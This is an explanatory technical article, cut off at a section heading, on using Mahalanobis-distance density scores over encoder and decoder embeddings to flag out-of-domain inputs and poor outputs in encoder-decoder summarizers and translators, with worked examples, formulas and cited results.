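# Input density and output density as warning signals in encoder-decoder text generators

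## Two places to measure unfamiliarity in a text generator

An encoder-decoder text generator is a neural network that turns one text into another, such as a news article into a summary or an English sentence into a French one. Its encoder converts the source text into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder uses those vectors to produce the output one word or word fragment at a time. These models tend to perform well on texts that resemble their training data and less reliably on other texts. They produce an output either way, so their users need a way to tell when a particular case has gone wrong or probably will.

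Two signals of unfamiliarity require little extra computation because they use vectors that the model already computes. An input density score measures how far the encoder's vectors for a source text lie from its vectors for the training texts. An output density score makes the same comparison with the decoder's vectors for the text that the model has produced. "Density" refers to how closely training cases cluster in each region of the vector space. A case in a nearly empty region gets a high score, which marks it as unfamiliar. Which score an operator should prefer depends on whether the warning is meant to detect material from a new source or a bad output.

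### From article to summary

Suppose a summarizer receives a BBC report about a flood. Software first splits the report into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. A short report might have 400 of them. The encoder gives each token a starting vector and passes all 400 vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes a weighted portion of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, so "bank" in a sentence about a river gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about a loan. The vector a layer produces for a token is called that token's hidden state. The encoder's last layer produces 400 hidden states, one per source token.

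The decoder begins with a start marker and no text. Its layers attend to the output tokens so far and to the encoder's 400 final hidden states. The second kind of attention, called cross-attention, carries the content of the report into the summary. The network then uses the decoder's last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection procedure picks one token, perhaps "Hundreds", and appends it to the output. The decoder runs again for each new token until the procedure picks an end-of-text marker.

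Encoder tokens draw on the words on both sides of them. In the decoder, a mask blocks attention to later output tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the mask sets those tokens' attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces their weight to zero. The encoder's hidden states are complete before the decoder produces its first token, so they are the same whatever summary follows. The decoder's hidden states depend on both the report and the summary so far.

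The encoder and decoder each produce one final-layer hidden state per token, so longer texts have more of them. To compare texts of different lengths, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged these states into one vector per text. The input embedding is the average of the encoder's final-layer hidden states over the source tokens. The output embedding is the average of the decoder's final-layer hidden states over the output tokens. In the translation model they trained, each embedding had 512 numbers.

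### Training data, domains and models

Developers usually pretrain such a model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of one task. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summarizer on XSum, a dataset that pairs BBC News articles with summaries, typically one sentence long. For that model, other BBC articles are in-domain because they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, while articles and conversations from other sources are out-of-domain.

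Researchers divide out-of-domain data into near shift, where the new dataset resembles the training data, and far shift, where it does not. For the BBC summarizer, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail are a near shift, and the chat dialogues in SAMSum are a far one. Ren and colleagues checked this division by combining the distinct words of the BBC training articles with those of each test set and calculating what share appeared in both. The share was 32 percent for BBC articles held out of training, 31 percent for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 10 percent for SAMSum. Judged by single words, near shift hardly differs from no shift, which suggests it may be hard to detect.

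Four pretrained models recur in the experiments. Google pretrained PEGASUS, the model behind the BBC summarizer, to regenerate whole sentences removed from documents. Facebook pretrained BART to restore deliberately corrupted text. mBART is BART's multilingual counterpart, which researchers mostly fine-tune for translation. T5, also from Google, handles every task by converting input text into output text.

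All four appeared in 2019 or 2020, and most direct comparisons of input and output density date from 2022 and 2023. Since then the field has largely moved to decoder-only models, which process the prompt and the answer as a single sequence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, question whether the evidence justified such a complete move. In their tests, encoder-decoders of up to about 8 billion parameters matched or outperformed decoder-only models after instruction tuning, and ran more efficiently.

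Encoder-decoders are still used where source and output are clearly separate. In speech recognition, where the source is audio instead of text, Cohere (2026) released an encoder-decoder in March 2026 that immediately ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard for English. Some recent translation systems use encoder-decoders and others don't. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents one that translates from 1,600 languages into 250, alongside a decoder-only system, while *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relied on large language models to draft translations and choose among them. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025), a recent addition to the T5 family, turns Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders that accept images and long documents.

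### Why a warning is useful

Ren and colleagues ran their BBC-trained PEGASUS on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For an article about a Kansas City driver who fled from police and crashed into a bridge, the model produced the summary "All images are copyrighted." It produced the same sentence for an article about a Dorset man who had found a skull-shaped crisp. Both summaries had a median rating of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ren and colleagues describe this as a common failure but give no cause. A reasonable guess is that some BBC picture galleries in the training set had this sentence where the summary would normally be.

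That sentence would pass a grammar check and a filter for garbled or offensive text. The error shows only when the summary is compared with the article, and a summary is of little use if readers have to make that comparison themselves. Newer encoder-decoders have similar problems. Cohere recommends putting a noise filter in front of its speech recognizer, because the model can turn faint background noise into words that nobody spoke. In *VISAI OpenSpeech*, a report on a recognizer for Thai, English and Chinese, Chaksangchaichot (2026) found that the decoder sometimes repeated a phrase until it hit the length limit. Reducing the problem took extra fine-tuning.

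The model's own probabilities are an obvious place to look for a warning. Perplexity measures how improbable the output was under those probabilities, averaged over its tokens. For an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ produced from a source text $x$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; if every token had a probability of one tenth, it would be 10. Perplexity costs almost nothing, since the decoder computes the probabilities in any case, but Ren and colleagues found it a poor detector of new domains and turned to the hidden states instead.

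### New input and bad output

The copyright notice was a bad output on an out-of-domain article, so an alarm for new domains and an alarm for bad outputs should both have gone off. But a model can also produce a good output from an out-of-domain input. Suppose the BBC-trained summarizer receives a press release in which a county library announces longer opening hours. The training data contained nothing from that library. Yet the release is short and puts its main point in the opening line, and the model correctly summarizes it as "The county library will stay open until nine on weekdays." Only the alarm for new domains should go off here.

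Now suppose the model receives a BBC court report about two brothers, one jailed and the other acquitted. The report is an entirely ordinary input for this model. The summary is a fluent sentence in BBC style, but it names the wrong brother as the one in jail. The alarm for new domains should stay silent here, but a reader needs the alarm for bad outputs to go off.

Good summaries of out-of-domain articles are common. The PEGASUS model that produced the copyright notice also summarized a Daily Mail-style football story, writing that the interim manager of Rangers was already looking at transfer targets although he might not stay at the club. Raters gave that summary 4 points out of 5. Across 100 articles from each source, the ratings collected by Ren and colleagues average about 3.1 points for CNN and the Daily Mail, against 3.5 for the BBC. A system that refused every article from a new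 publisher would discard many usable summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore propose selective generation, in which the system shows an output when its predicted quality is high enough and otherwise abstains, for instance by hiding the text.

Researchers use different measures of success for these jobs. For detecting new domains, the usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) interpret it as the probability that a random in-domain case gets a lower score than a random out-of-domain one. Suppose three BBC articles have input density scores of 2, 3 and 5, and three chat dialogues have scores of 4, 6 and 9. The dialogue scores higher in eight of the nine possible article-dialogue pairs. The exception is the dialogue at 4 paired with the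 article at 5. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, regardless of the quality of the summaries. An uninformative score would give an AUROC near 0.5, and one that separated the groups completely would give 1.0.

Researchers often use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same cases, to measure how well a score predicts bad outputs. For example, raters might give four summaries, A to D, marks of 5, 4, 3 and 1, while the summaries' density scores are 10, 30, 20 and 40. A useful warning score should be low where the mark is high, so researchers reverse its sign before comparing the rankings. Four summaries make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, because B has a better mark than C but also a higher density score. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It ranges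 from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on only 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### Density scores before text generation

The technique came from image classification, where a network assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual measure of a classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top class, but that probability can be high even for pictures unlike anything in the training set. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the network's internal vectors instead. It modelled the training vectors of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a center and a spread in each direction, and used one shared estimate of the spread for all classes. A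 new picture's score was its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which counts a step in a direction where the training data vary little as larger than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot.

In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then showed it pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of the familiar photographs, the classifier's top-class probability rejected 32 percent of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis distance rejected 55 percent, and ODIN, the strongest earlier method, rejected 87 percent. The distance beat ODIN only after two additions. Altering each picture slightly before scoring it raised the distance's rejection rate to 92 percent, combining distances from several layers of the network raised it to 91 percent when used alone, and using both raised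 it to 96 percent.

Podolskiy and colleagues extended the Mahalanobis distance to text, in the classifiers that dialogue systems use to recognize a user's intent. One of their datasets, CLINC150, has 150 intents, plus requests that fit none of them. With RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for top-class probability. When the threshold was strict enough to catch 95 percent of the requests that fit no intent, the distance wrongly rejected about 7 percent of legitimate requests, and top-class probability about 12 percent. The system still wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", which fits none of the intents but is close to the one for sending a text message.

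Both methods rely on class labels. Fine-tuning a classifier pulls the examples of each class into a tight cluster, and Podolskiy and colleagues attribute much of the distance's success to those clusters. A set of news articles and summaries has no such labels, so Ren and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to the input embeddings of 10,000 sampled training articles. Summarizers also differ from classifiers in their output. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so only the label and its probability can be compared with past outputs. A summarizer returns text with its own hidden states, and Ren and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to the output embeddings of those articles' reference summaries.

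## How the two scores are computed

The input and output density scores apply the same arithmetic to different vectors. In symbols, the input embedding $z$ averages the encoder's final-layer states $h_1, \dots, h_L$ over the $L$ source tokens, and the output embedding $w$ averages the decoder's states $g_1, \dots, g_T$ over the $T$ output tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i.$$

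Both are lists of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model's hidden states.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Gaussian that Ren and colleagues fit to the training embeddings has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d$-by-$d$ table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

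Despite its name, this is a squared distance. If the numbers in the embedding vary independently, the formula squares each number's deviation from the mean, divides it by that number's variance, and adds up the results. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance where the variance is 1, but only 2.25 where the variance is 4. If the numbers vary together, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is equivalent to rotating the axes to remove the correlations and then doing the same calculation. The output score uses the same formula on $w$, with its own mean and covariance.

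An ordinary in-domain text has an MD of about $d$, not zero, because each of the $d$ directions adds about 1 on average. In a perfectly Gaussian distribution with 512 dimensions, the distances average 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so an MD of 530 would be unremarkable and one of 700 would be very rare.

Averaging the last layer is one way to get a single vector per text. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, also tried taking the maximum of each dimension across tokens, and using all layers instead of the last. They judged the last-layer average the most stable. When they used the encoder of an English-Russian mBART model to detect audiobook transcripts, the last-layer average reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the all-layer average and 0.63 for the last-layer maximum. On Reddit comments, the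 all-layer average was slightly better, at 0.75 compared with 0.72 for the last-layer average.

MD is a density score in a literal sense. Under the fitted Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood of an embedding is

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where the determinant $|\Sigma|$ grows with the volume of the cloud. The last two terms are the same for every text. Ranking texts by MD is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable the Gaussian makes them.

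### Subtracting a background

Mahalanobis distance (MD), which measures how improbable an input is, is a poor way to detect new data that resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in classifiers in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and showed it photographs from the similar CIFAR-10. Then they split each picture's MD into contributions from separate directions. In the 120 directions where the training data varied most, the CIFAR-10 pictures had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 pictures. In all the other directions the two sets had similar distances, but those directions still made up a large part of the total MD.

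A simulation in the same paper illustrates the effect. Each data point has 1,024 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two familiar classes differ only in the first number, which centers on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. For the outliers, it centers on −3 or +3, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest class and adds 64 to the MD. The other 1,023 numbers add 1,023 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45 across data points. The outliers' large deviation in the first number is therefore modest relative to the variation in the total, and the AUROC is only 0.83.

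To fix this, Ren, Fort and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to the whole training set, without regard to class, and subtracted the distance to it from the distance to the nearest class. They called the result relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). The two Gaussians are almost identical in the 1,023 uninformative directions, so their contributions cancel. They differ in the first direction, so the outliers stand out. The AUROC rose to 1.00 in the simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the photographs.

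Subtraction helps less where training has removed the uninformative directions. With BERT, a pretrained text encoder, on the CLINC150 intents, using RMD instead of MD raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the intent labels, MD reached 0.979 and RMD 0.976. Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning with labels leaves mostly features that separate familiar from unfamiliar cases.

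For summarizers and translators, which have no classes, Ren and colleagues used the fine-tuning domain in place of the class and a large, varied collection of other text as the background:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(z; \mu_0, \Sigma_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background embeddings. A low score means that the text fits the training domain better than it fits text at large. This is a comparison between two explanations of the text, whereas MD tests only one.

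### The text behind each Gaussian

The full method needs four Gaussians, two for the input and two for the output. For the summarizer, Ren and colleagues used the 10,000 XSum examples and 10,000 documents from C4, a large English collection of web pages. For the English-French translator, they used 100,000 sentence pairs from its training data, WMT15, and 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web.

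| Gaussian | Summarizer | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Input, in-domain | BBC articles | English sentences from WMT15 |
| Input, background | C4 web pages | English sentences from ParaCrawl |
| Output, in-domain | Reference summaries of the BBC articles | Reference translations of the WMT15 sentences |
| Output, background | The model's own summaries of the C4 pages | The model's own translations of the ParaCrawl sentences |

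For both input rows, the software runs real source texts through the encoder and averages the hidden states. The output rows use two different methods. For the in-domain Gaussian, the software feeds the human-written reference through the decoder, so that at each position the decoder attends to the reference tokens so far instead of tokens it generated, and then averages the resulting hidden states. For the background Gaussian, the model generates its own summary or translation, and the software averages the hidden states for those generated tokens. The finished system also uses generated tokens for every case it scores, whether in-domain or not.

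Ren and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Web pages rarely come with reference summaries, so using the model's own output avoids the need for paired data. A model working outside its domain may also produce visibly defective text, which sharpens the contrast with good in-domain references. The drawback is that the output RMD reflects differences between human and machine writing as well as differences between domains.

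The arithmetic does not require that choice. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) fit their in-domain output model to text that the summarizer or translator generated from the training inputs, without using references. An operator who fitted the four Gaussians this way would compare generated text only with other generated text.

The choice of background corpus seems to matter less. ParaCrawl suited the translation model because that model handles one sentence at a time. When Ren and colleagues repeated the translation test with C4 pages split into sentences, the AUROC of the input RMD changed by 0.05 or less on eight of nine test sets. On the ninth, legal text, the AUROC was already worse than chance and fell further.

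### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example shows how MD and RMD can differ. Suppose the in-domain embeddings have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The background embeddings have a mean of (3, 0), with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in both sets, so each MD is a sum of two terms, one per coordinate.

The point (0, 3) lies three units above the in-domain mean. Its in-domain MD is $0^2/1 + 3^2/1 = 9$. Its background MD is $(0-3)^2/4 + 3^2/1 = 11.25$, so its RMD is $9 - 11.25 = -2.25$. The point (3, 0) lies three units to the right of the in-domain mean, and its in-domain MD is also 9. But it sits on the background mean, so its background MD is 0 and its RMD is $9 - 0 = 9$.

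| Point | In-domain MD | Background MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

MD treats (0, 3) and (3, 0) as equally unfamiliar. RMD gives them very different scores, because (3, 0) looks like typical background text, while (0, 3) is unusual by either standard.

The first two rows show a weakness of RMD. The point (0, 3) has the same RMD as the in-domain mean because both Gaussians have the same vertical center and spread, so the vertical terms cancel. Even the point (0, 100), with an MD of 10,000, would have an RMD of −2.25. This cancellation removes noise from uninformative directions, but it also removes any real warning signal in them. A text that is very unlike both the training domain and the background can therefore get a low RMD, so an operator concerned about such texts has reason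 to monitor plain MD as well.

Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative RMD as relatively in-domain and a positive one as out-of-domain. Zero is not quite the right dividing line. Subtracting the two Gaussian log-likelihoods gives

$$\log p(z) - \log p_0(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma| - \mathrm{RMD}(z)\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the background Gaussian. RMD leaves out the two determinant terms. In the example $|\Sigma| = 1$ and $|\Sigma_0| = 4$, so the two Gaussians are equally likely where the RMD is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The last row of the table falls in the gap. Its RMD of 0.63 is positive, but the in-domain Gaussian gives that point about 1.5 times the density that the background does.

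The gap can be much larger in a real model. If the background's variance were 20 percent larger than the training domain's in each of 512 directions, a text with an RMD of about 93 would be equally likely under both Gaussians. The missing terms are the same for every text, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking, AUROC or Kendall's tau. It does matter when the alarm threshold is set at zero. A safer threshold is one based on the scores of in-domain texts held out of the fitting, such as their 95th percentile.

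### A classifier in place of the Gaussians

Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell in-domain embeddings from background embeddings. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant. The sum is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the text belongs to the background. They used the logit itself as a density score, which they called "binary logits", with one version for inputs and another for outputs. Converting it to a probability would make extreme scores hard to tell apart, since logits of 10 and 20 both give probabilities above 0.9999.

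The logit and the RMD are close relatives. Assume equal numbers of in-domain and background texts, with a Gaussian for each. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of background are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{background}\mid z)}{P(\text{in-domain}\mid z)} = \log p_0(z) - \log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \text{constant}.$$

Each MD contains a term that is quadratic in $z$, namely $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ for the in-domain Gaussian and $z^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}z$ for the background. If the two covariance matrices are equal, these terms cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

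$$(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu - \mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right),$$

which is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ plus a constant, exactly the form that logistic regression learns. RMD thus reduces to a linear classifier when the training domain and the background have the same covariance.

If both background variances in the two-dimensional example are changed to 1, the RMD of a point at horizontal position $x$ becomes $x^2 - (x-3)^2 = 6x - 9$. This is zero on a single vertical line at $x = 1.5$, and everything to the left counts as in-domain. The point (−4, 0) scores −33, the lowest and so the most strongly in-domain score so far, although it lies farther from the in-domain mean than any point in the table. With the original variances its RMD is +3.75, because the wider background Gaussian fits it better than the in-domain Gaussian does. A linear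 score only separates texts by which side of a boundary they are on, and it keeps falling as a text moves past the training domain, away from the background.

For 512-number embeddings, the classifier learns 513 values, while the two Gaussians behind an RMD need more than 260,000. Training fits the classifier's weights specifically to separate the two collections, and the classifier does not depend on either having a Gaussian shape.

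### Robust density estimation

A covariance matrix in hundreds of dimensions is hard to estimate accurately. The large version of PEGASUS has hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so each covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, which Ren and colleagues estimated from 10,000 texts. Even if the embeddings were perfectly Gaussian, a new in-domain article would have an average MD of about 1,140 instead of the ideal 1,024, because the estimated matrix also fits chance patterns in its sample. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, a 2022 conference paper, demonstrates the effect on simulated data. Gaussians fitted to a sample tended to reject new points from the same source, and the error made outliers close to the known data hard to detect. The error grew with the number of dimensions and shrank with sample size. RMD avoids part of the problem because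 the error inflates both of its distances in a similar way.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust density estimation (RDE) to address two further difficulties. The method is meant to detect texts in which an attacker has swapped a few words to fool a classifier. In the features of BERT and a similar encoder, the variance in some directions was as small as $10^{-12}$. Because MD divides by the variance, a deviation of one millionth in such a direction counts as much as a typical deviation in any other, and rounding errors can dominate the score. The features also contained outliers, which pull the mean toward themselves and inflate the covariance.

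RDE first deals with the tiny variances by keeping only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the data, including curved ones, which it finds with kernel principal component analysis. It then estimates the mean and covariance with the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which searches for the subset of training points whose covariance has the smallest determinant and ignores the rest. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half of the points, which would be about 5,050 for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

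A one-dimensional example shows what this achieves. The training values −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 30 have a mean of about 5.2 and a variance of about 151, both inflated by the outlier 30. A new value of 20 then has an MD of about 1.5 and looks ordinary. The tightest four values, −2, −1, 0 and 1, have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of about 1.7. With that mean and variance, the new value has an MD of about 252.

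Checking every subset of 10,000 points is impossible, so software uses a shortcut called FAST-MCD. It picks a starting subset, computes its mean and covariance, uses them to measure the distance of every point, and makes the closest points the new subset. Repeating this never raises the determinant. The process may settle on a subset that is not the best, and *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes the usual precaution of starting from many subsets and keeping the best result. Two rounds are usually enough to show which starts are promising. The review *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) also describes a version that works with more dimensions than data points, by adding a correction that keeps the matrix invertible.

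Reducing the dimensions produced most of the benefit in the experiments by Yoo and colleagues. On film reviews with one common attack, a plain Gaussian on BERT features reached an AUROC of 0.945. Dimension reduction raised it to 0.968, and the robust covariance to 0.977. In 2023 Vazhentsev and colleagues extended plain MD and RDE to encoder-decoder models, applying each to the encoder's average and to the decoder's.

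RDE and RMD are both meant to keep uninformative directions from dominating the score, but RDE discards directions in which the training data vary little, while RMD cancels directions in which the domain looks like the background. Ren, Fort and colleagues also tried discarding directions. On their photographs, keeping the top 76 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.797, slightly below RMD's 0.811. But they had to try every possible number on the test data to find 76, which an operator facing unknown inputs can't do. Discarding also risks removing the very directions in which a new kind of text deviates.

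The scores also assume that the feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of feature vectors in image classifiers vary strongly, in a way that a Gaussian fits poorly. Scaling every vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussian reduced the mismatch.

### Measuring tokens one at a time

All of these scores begin with an average over tokens, which can hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts in which each token is a point in two dimensions. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text. Their method, AP-OOD, uses a weighted average instead and learns to give more weight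 to the most informative tokens. With equal weights and one learned direction per dimension, AP-OOD reduces to ordinary MD.

A simpler remedy is to compute a distance for every token and average them. If each cluster of tokens in the same example has a standard deviation of 0.1, a Gaussian fitted to the familiar tokens is a long, thin ellipse through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Familiar tokens have an average MD of 2, and unfamiliar ones about 200.

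In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to decoder-only models such as Llama 3.1. They computed the distance at every layer and fed the results, together with the probability of the whole answer, to a linear regression that predicts quality. Because the pretraining data of such models is vast, usually secret and uneven in quality, they fitted the Gaussian instead to tokens from the model's own answers that had passed a quality check. A high score therefore means "unlike this model's good answers" rather than "unlike the training data".

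Researchers still use the older family for comparison. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) include Gaussian-based distances among the 46 estimators they test on decoder-only chat models. They set aside 1,000 examples from each dataset for methods that need fitting.

### What scoring costs

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed their methods on English-to-German translation with mBART, using the WMT17 test sentences and scrambled versions of them. Generating the translations took 150.3 seconds. MD added 2.0 seconds for the encoder and 0.5 for the decoder. The encoder figure has a standard deviation of 2.9 seconds, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of which is faster. RDE added 14.6 seconds for the encoder and 20.1 for the decoder.

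The alternatives were far slower. An ensemble of five separately trained models, whose disagreement serves as the warning signal, took 9,532.9 seconds. Translating each sentence several times with parts of one network randomly switched off, then comparing the results, took about 4,110 seconds.

The paper's text gives the density methods' overhead as 18 to 20 percent of a single model's running time, which does not match these figures. One gets that range by dividing the methods' total times by 834 seconds, the generation time listed for scores based on the model's output probabilities. Encoder MD adds 1.3 percent to the 150.3 seconds of generation, decoder MD adds 0.3 percent, and RDE adds 10 to 13 percent.

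MD takes little compute because one distance with 1,024-number embeddings requires about a million multiplications per sentence, while a model the size of mBART performs hundreds of millions for every token it generates. RMD needs a second distance, which brings its total to about two million per sentence.

Preparing the Gaussians takes longer, but an operator does it only once per model. The in-domain Gaussians need a single pass over each training example, because the reference text already exists and the decoder can process all its tokens at once. The output background Gaussian is the slowest to prepare because the model must first generate 10,000 summaries or 100,000 translations token by token. The input score doesn't require this step.

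## What each score can and cannot register

Both scores take little compute, so the choice between them depends on what each can detect. Some of this follows from their definitions and needs no testing.

### One source, several summaries

The input score depends on the source text alone. If a summarizer produces a faithful summary and a useless one from the same article, both have the same input MD and RMD, because neither formula includes the summary. The input score therefore can't be used to pick the best of several candidate translations, or to detect a damaged decoder if the encoder is intact.

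The score can still predict quality across different sources, since some articles are harder to summarize than others. If $q$ is the quality of an output and $x$ is its source, the variance of quality splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[q\mid x]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(q\mid x)].$$

Output quality varies between sources, in the average quality of their outputs, and among outputs from the same source. The input score can only track the variation between sources. If a system always produces the same output from the same source, that is the only variation there is, so in principle the source determines the quality completely. But the input score measures only how unusual the source is. The court report about the two brothers is an ordinary BBC article, so its input score is low whichever brother the summary says was jailed.

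The input score also depends on material that the summary may never use. Ren and colleagues removed the sentences of an article one at a time and recomputed its density score. In one news article from the web, embedded tweets with emojis raised the score, while the main text lowered it. The tweets would raise the input score even if the summarizer rightly ignored them.

### The same sentence under two sources

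The output score depends on the source as well as the output text, because cross-attention brings the source into each decoder state. If two sources lead to different next-token probabilities at some position, the states there must differ too. "All images are copyrighted" is probably much more predictable when the source is a picture gallery than when it is a report of a police chase. If so, the same words have different hidden states in the two cases, and normally different output scores.

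The output score could rise because a summary doesn't fit its article, a mismatch that a score based on the summary's text alone could not detect. It could also rise because the article is unusual, even if the summary is fine.

The Gaussian describes only where the decoder's states usually lie, so the method does not check the summary's claims. When the model writes the wrong brother's name, its states may look much like those for any name in any court report. The output score catches such a mistake only if the states are unusual.

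### Human text and generated text

Ren and colleagues fit one output Gaussian to human-written references and the other to generated text, so the output RMD mixes differences between domains with differences between human and generated text.

A two-dimensional model can separate the effect of domain, on the horizontal axis, from the difference between human and generated text, on the vertical axis. The model is an illustration, not a result from the paper. The variance is 1 in both directions. References center on (0, 0), generated in-domain summaries on (0, 2), and generated background summaries on (3, 2). A defective summary lies one unit above an ordinary one. The table compares the RMD under the original method with the RMD when both Gaussians are fitted to generated text.

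| Generated summary | Position | In-domain Gaussian from references | In-domain Gaussian from generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, ordinary | (0, 2) | −5 | −9 |
| In-domain, defective | (0, 3) | −1 | −9 |
| New domain, ordinary | (2, 2) | 7 | 3 |
| New domain, defective | (2, 3) | 11 | 3 |

Using references adds 4 to both ordinary summaries, which leaves their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But it adds 8 to both defective summaries, and that difference does affect the ranking. In general, let $\delta$ be the step from typical references to typical generated in-domain text, and let $s$ be the step from there to the output in question. With the variances scaled to 1, using references adds

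$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^\top s.$$

The first term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect AUROC. The second term, which varies between outputs, helps domain detection if out-of-domain outputs are less like human text than in-domain ones, as Ren and colleagues expected. It also raises the scores of defective in-domain summaries, which helps predict quality but causes false alarms when testing for new domains.

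Both terms affect a fixed threshold. An operator who sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out references would expect to flag 5 percent of in-domain cases, but in this model it would flag about 30 percent of the generated in-domain summaries. Setting the threshold using text that the model generated from in-domain sources fixes this.

Some published figures suggest that the choice of text used to fit the Gaussian matters in practice. The same expression applies to plain MD, which Ren and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both tested on a PEGASUS model trained on BBC articles. With CNN and Daily Mail articles as the new domain, the two teams obtained similar AUROCs for perplexity (0.424 and 0.417) and for input MD (0.651 and 0.690). For output MD, Ren and colleagues report 0.944 with a Gaussian fitted to references, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.627 with one fitted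 to generated text. On chat dialogues, the output MD figures are close, at 0.985 and 0.970. The teams ran separate experiments, so other differences may contribute, but the choice of fitting text is the most obvious explanation. If it is responsible, much of the output score's advantage on near shift comes from comparing generated text with human text.

### Short texts and noisy averages

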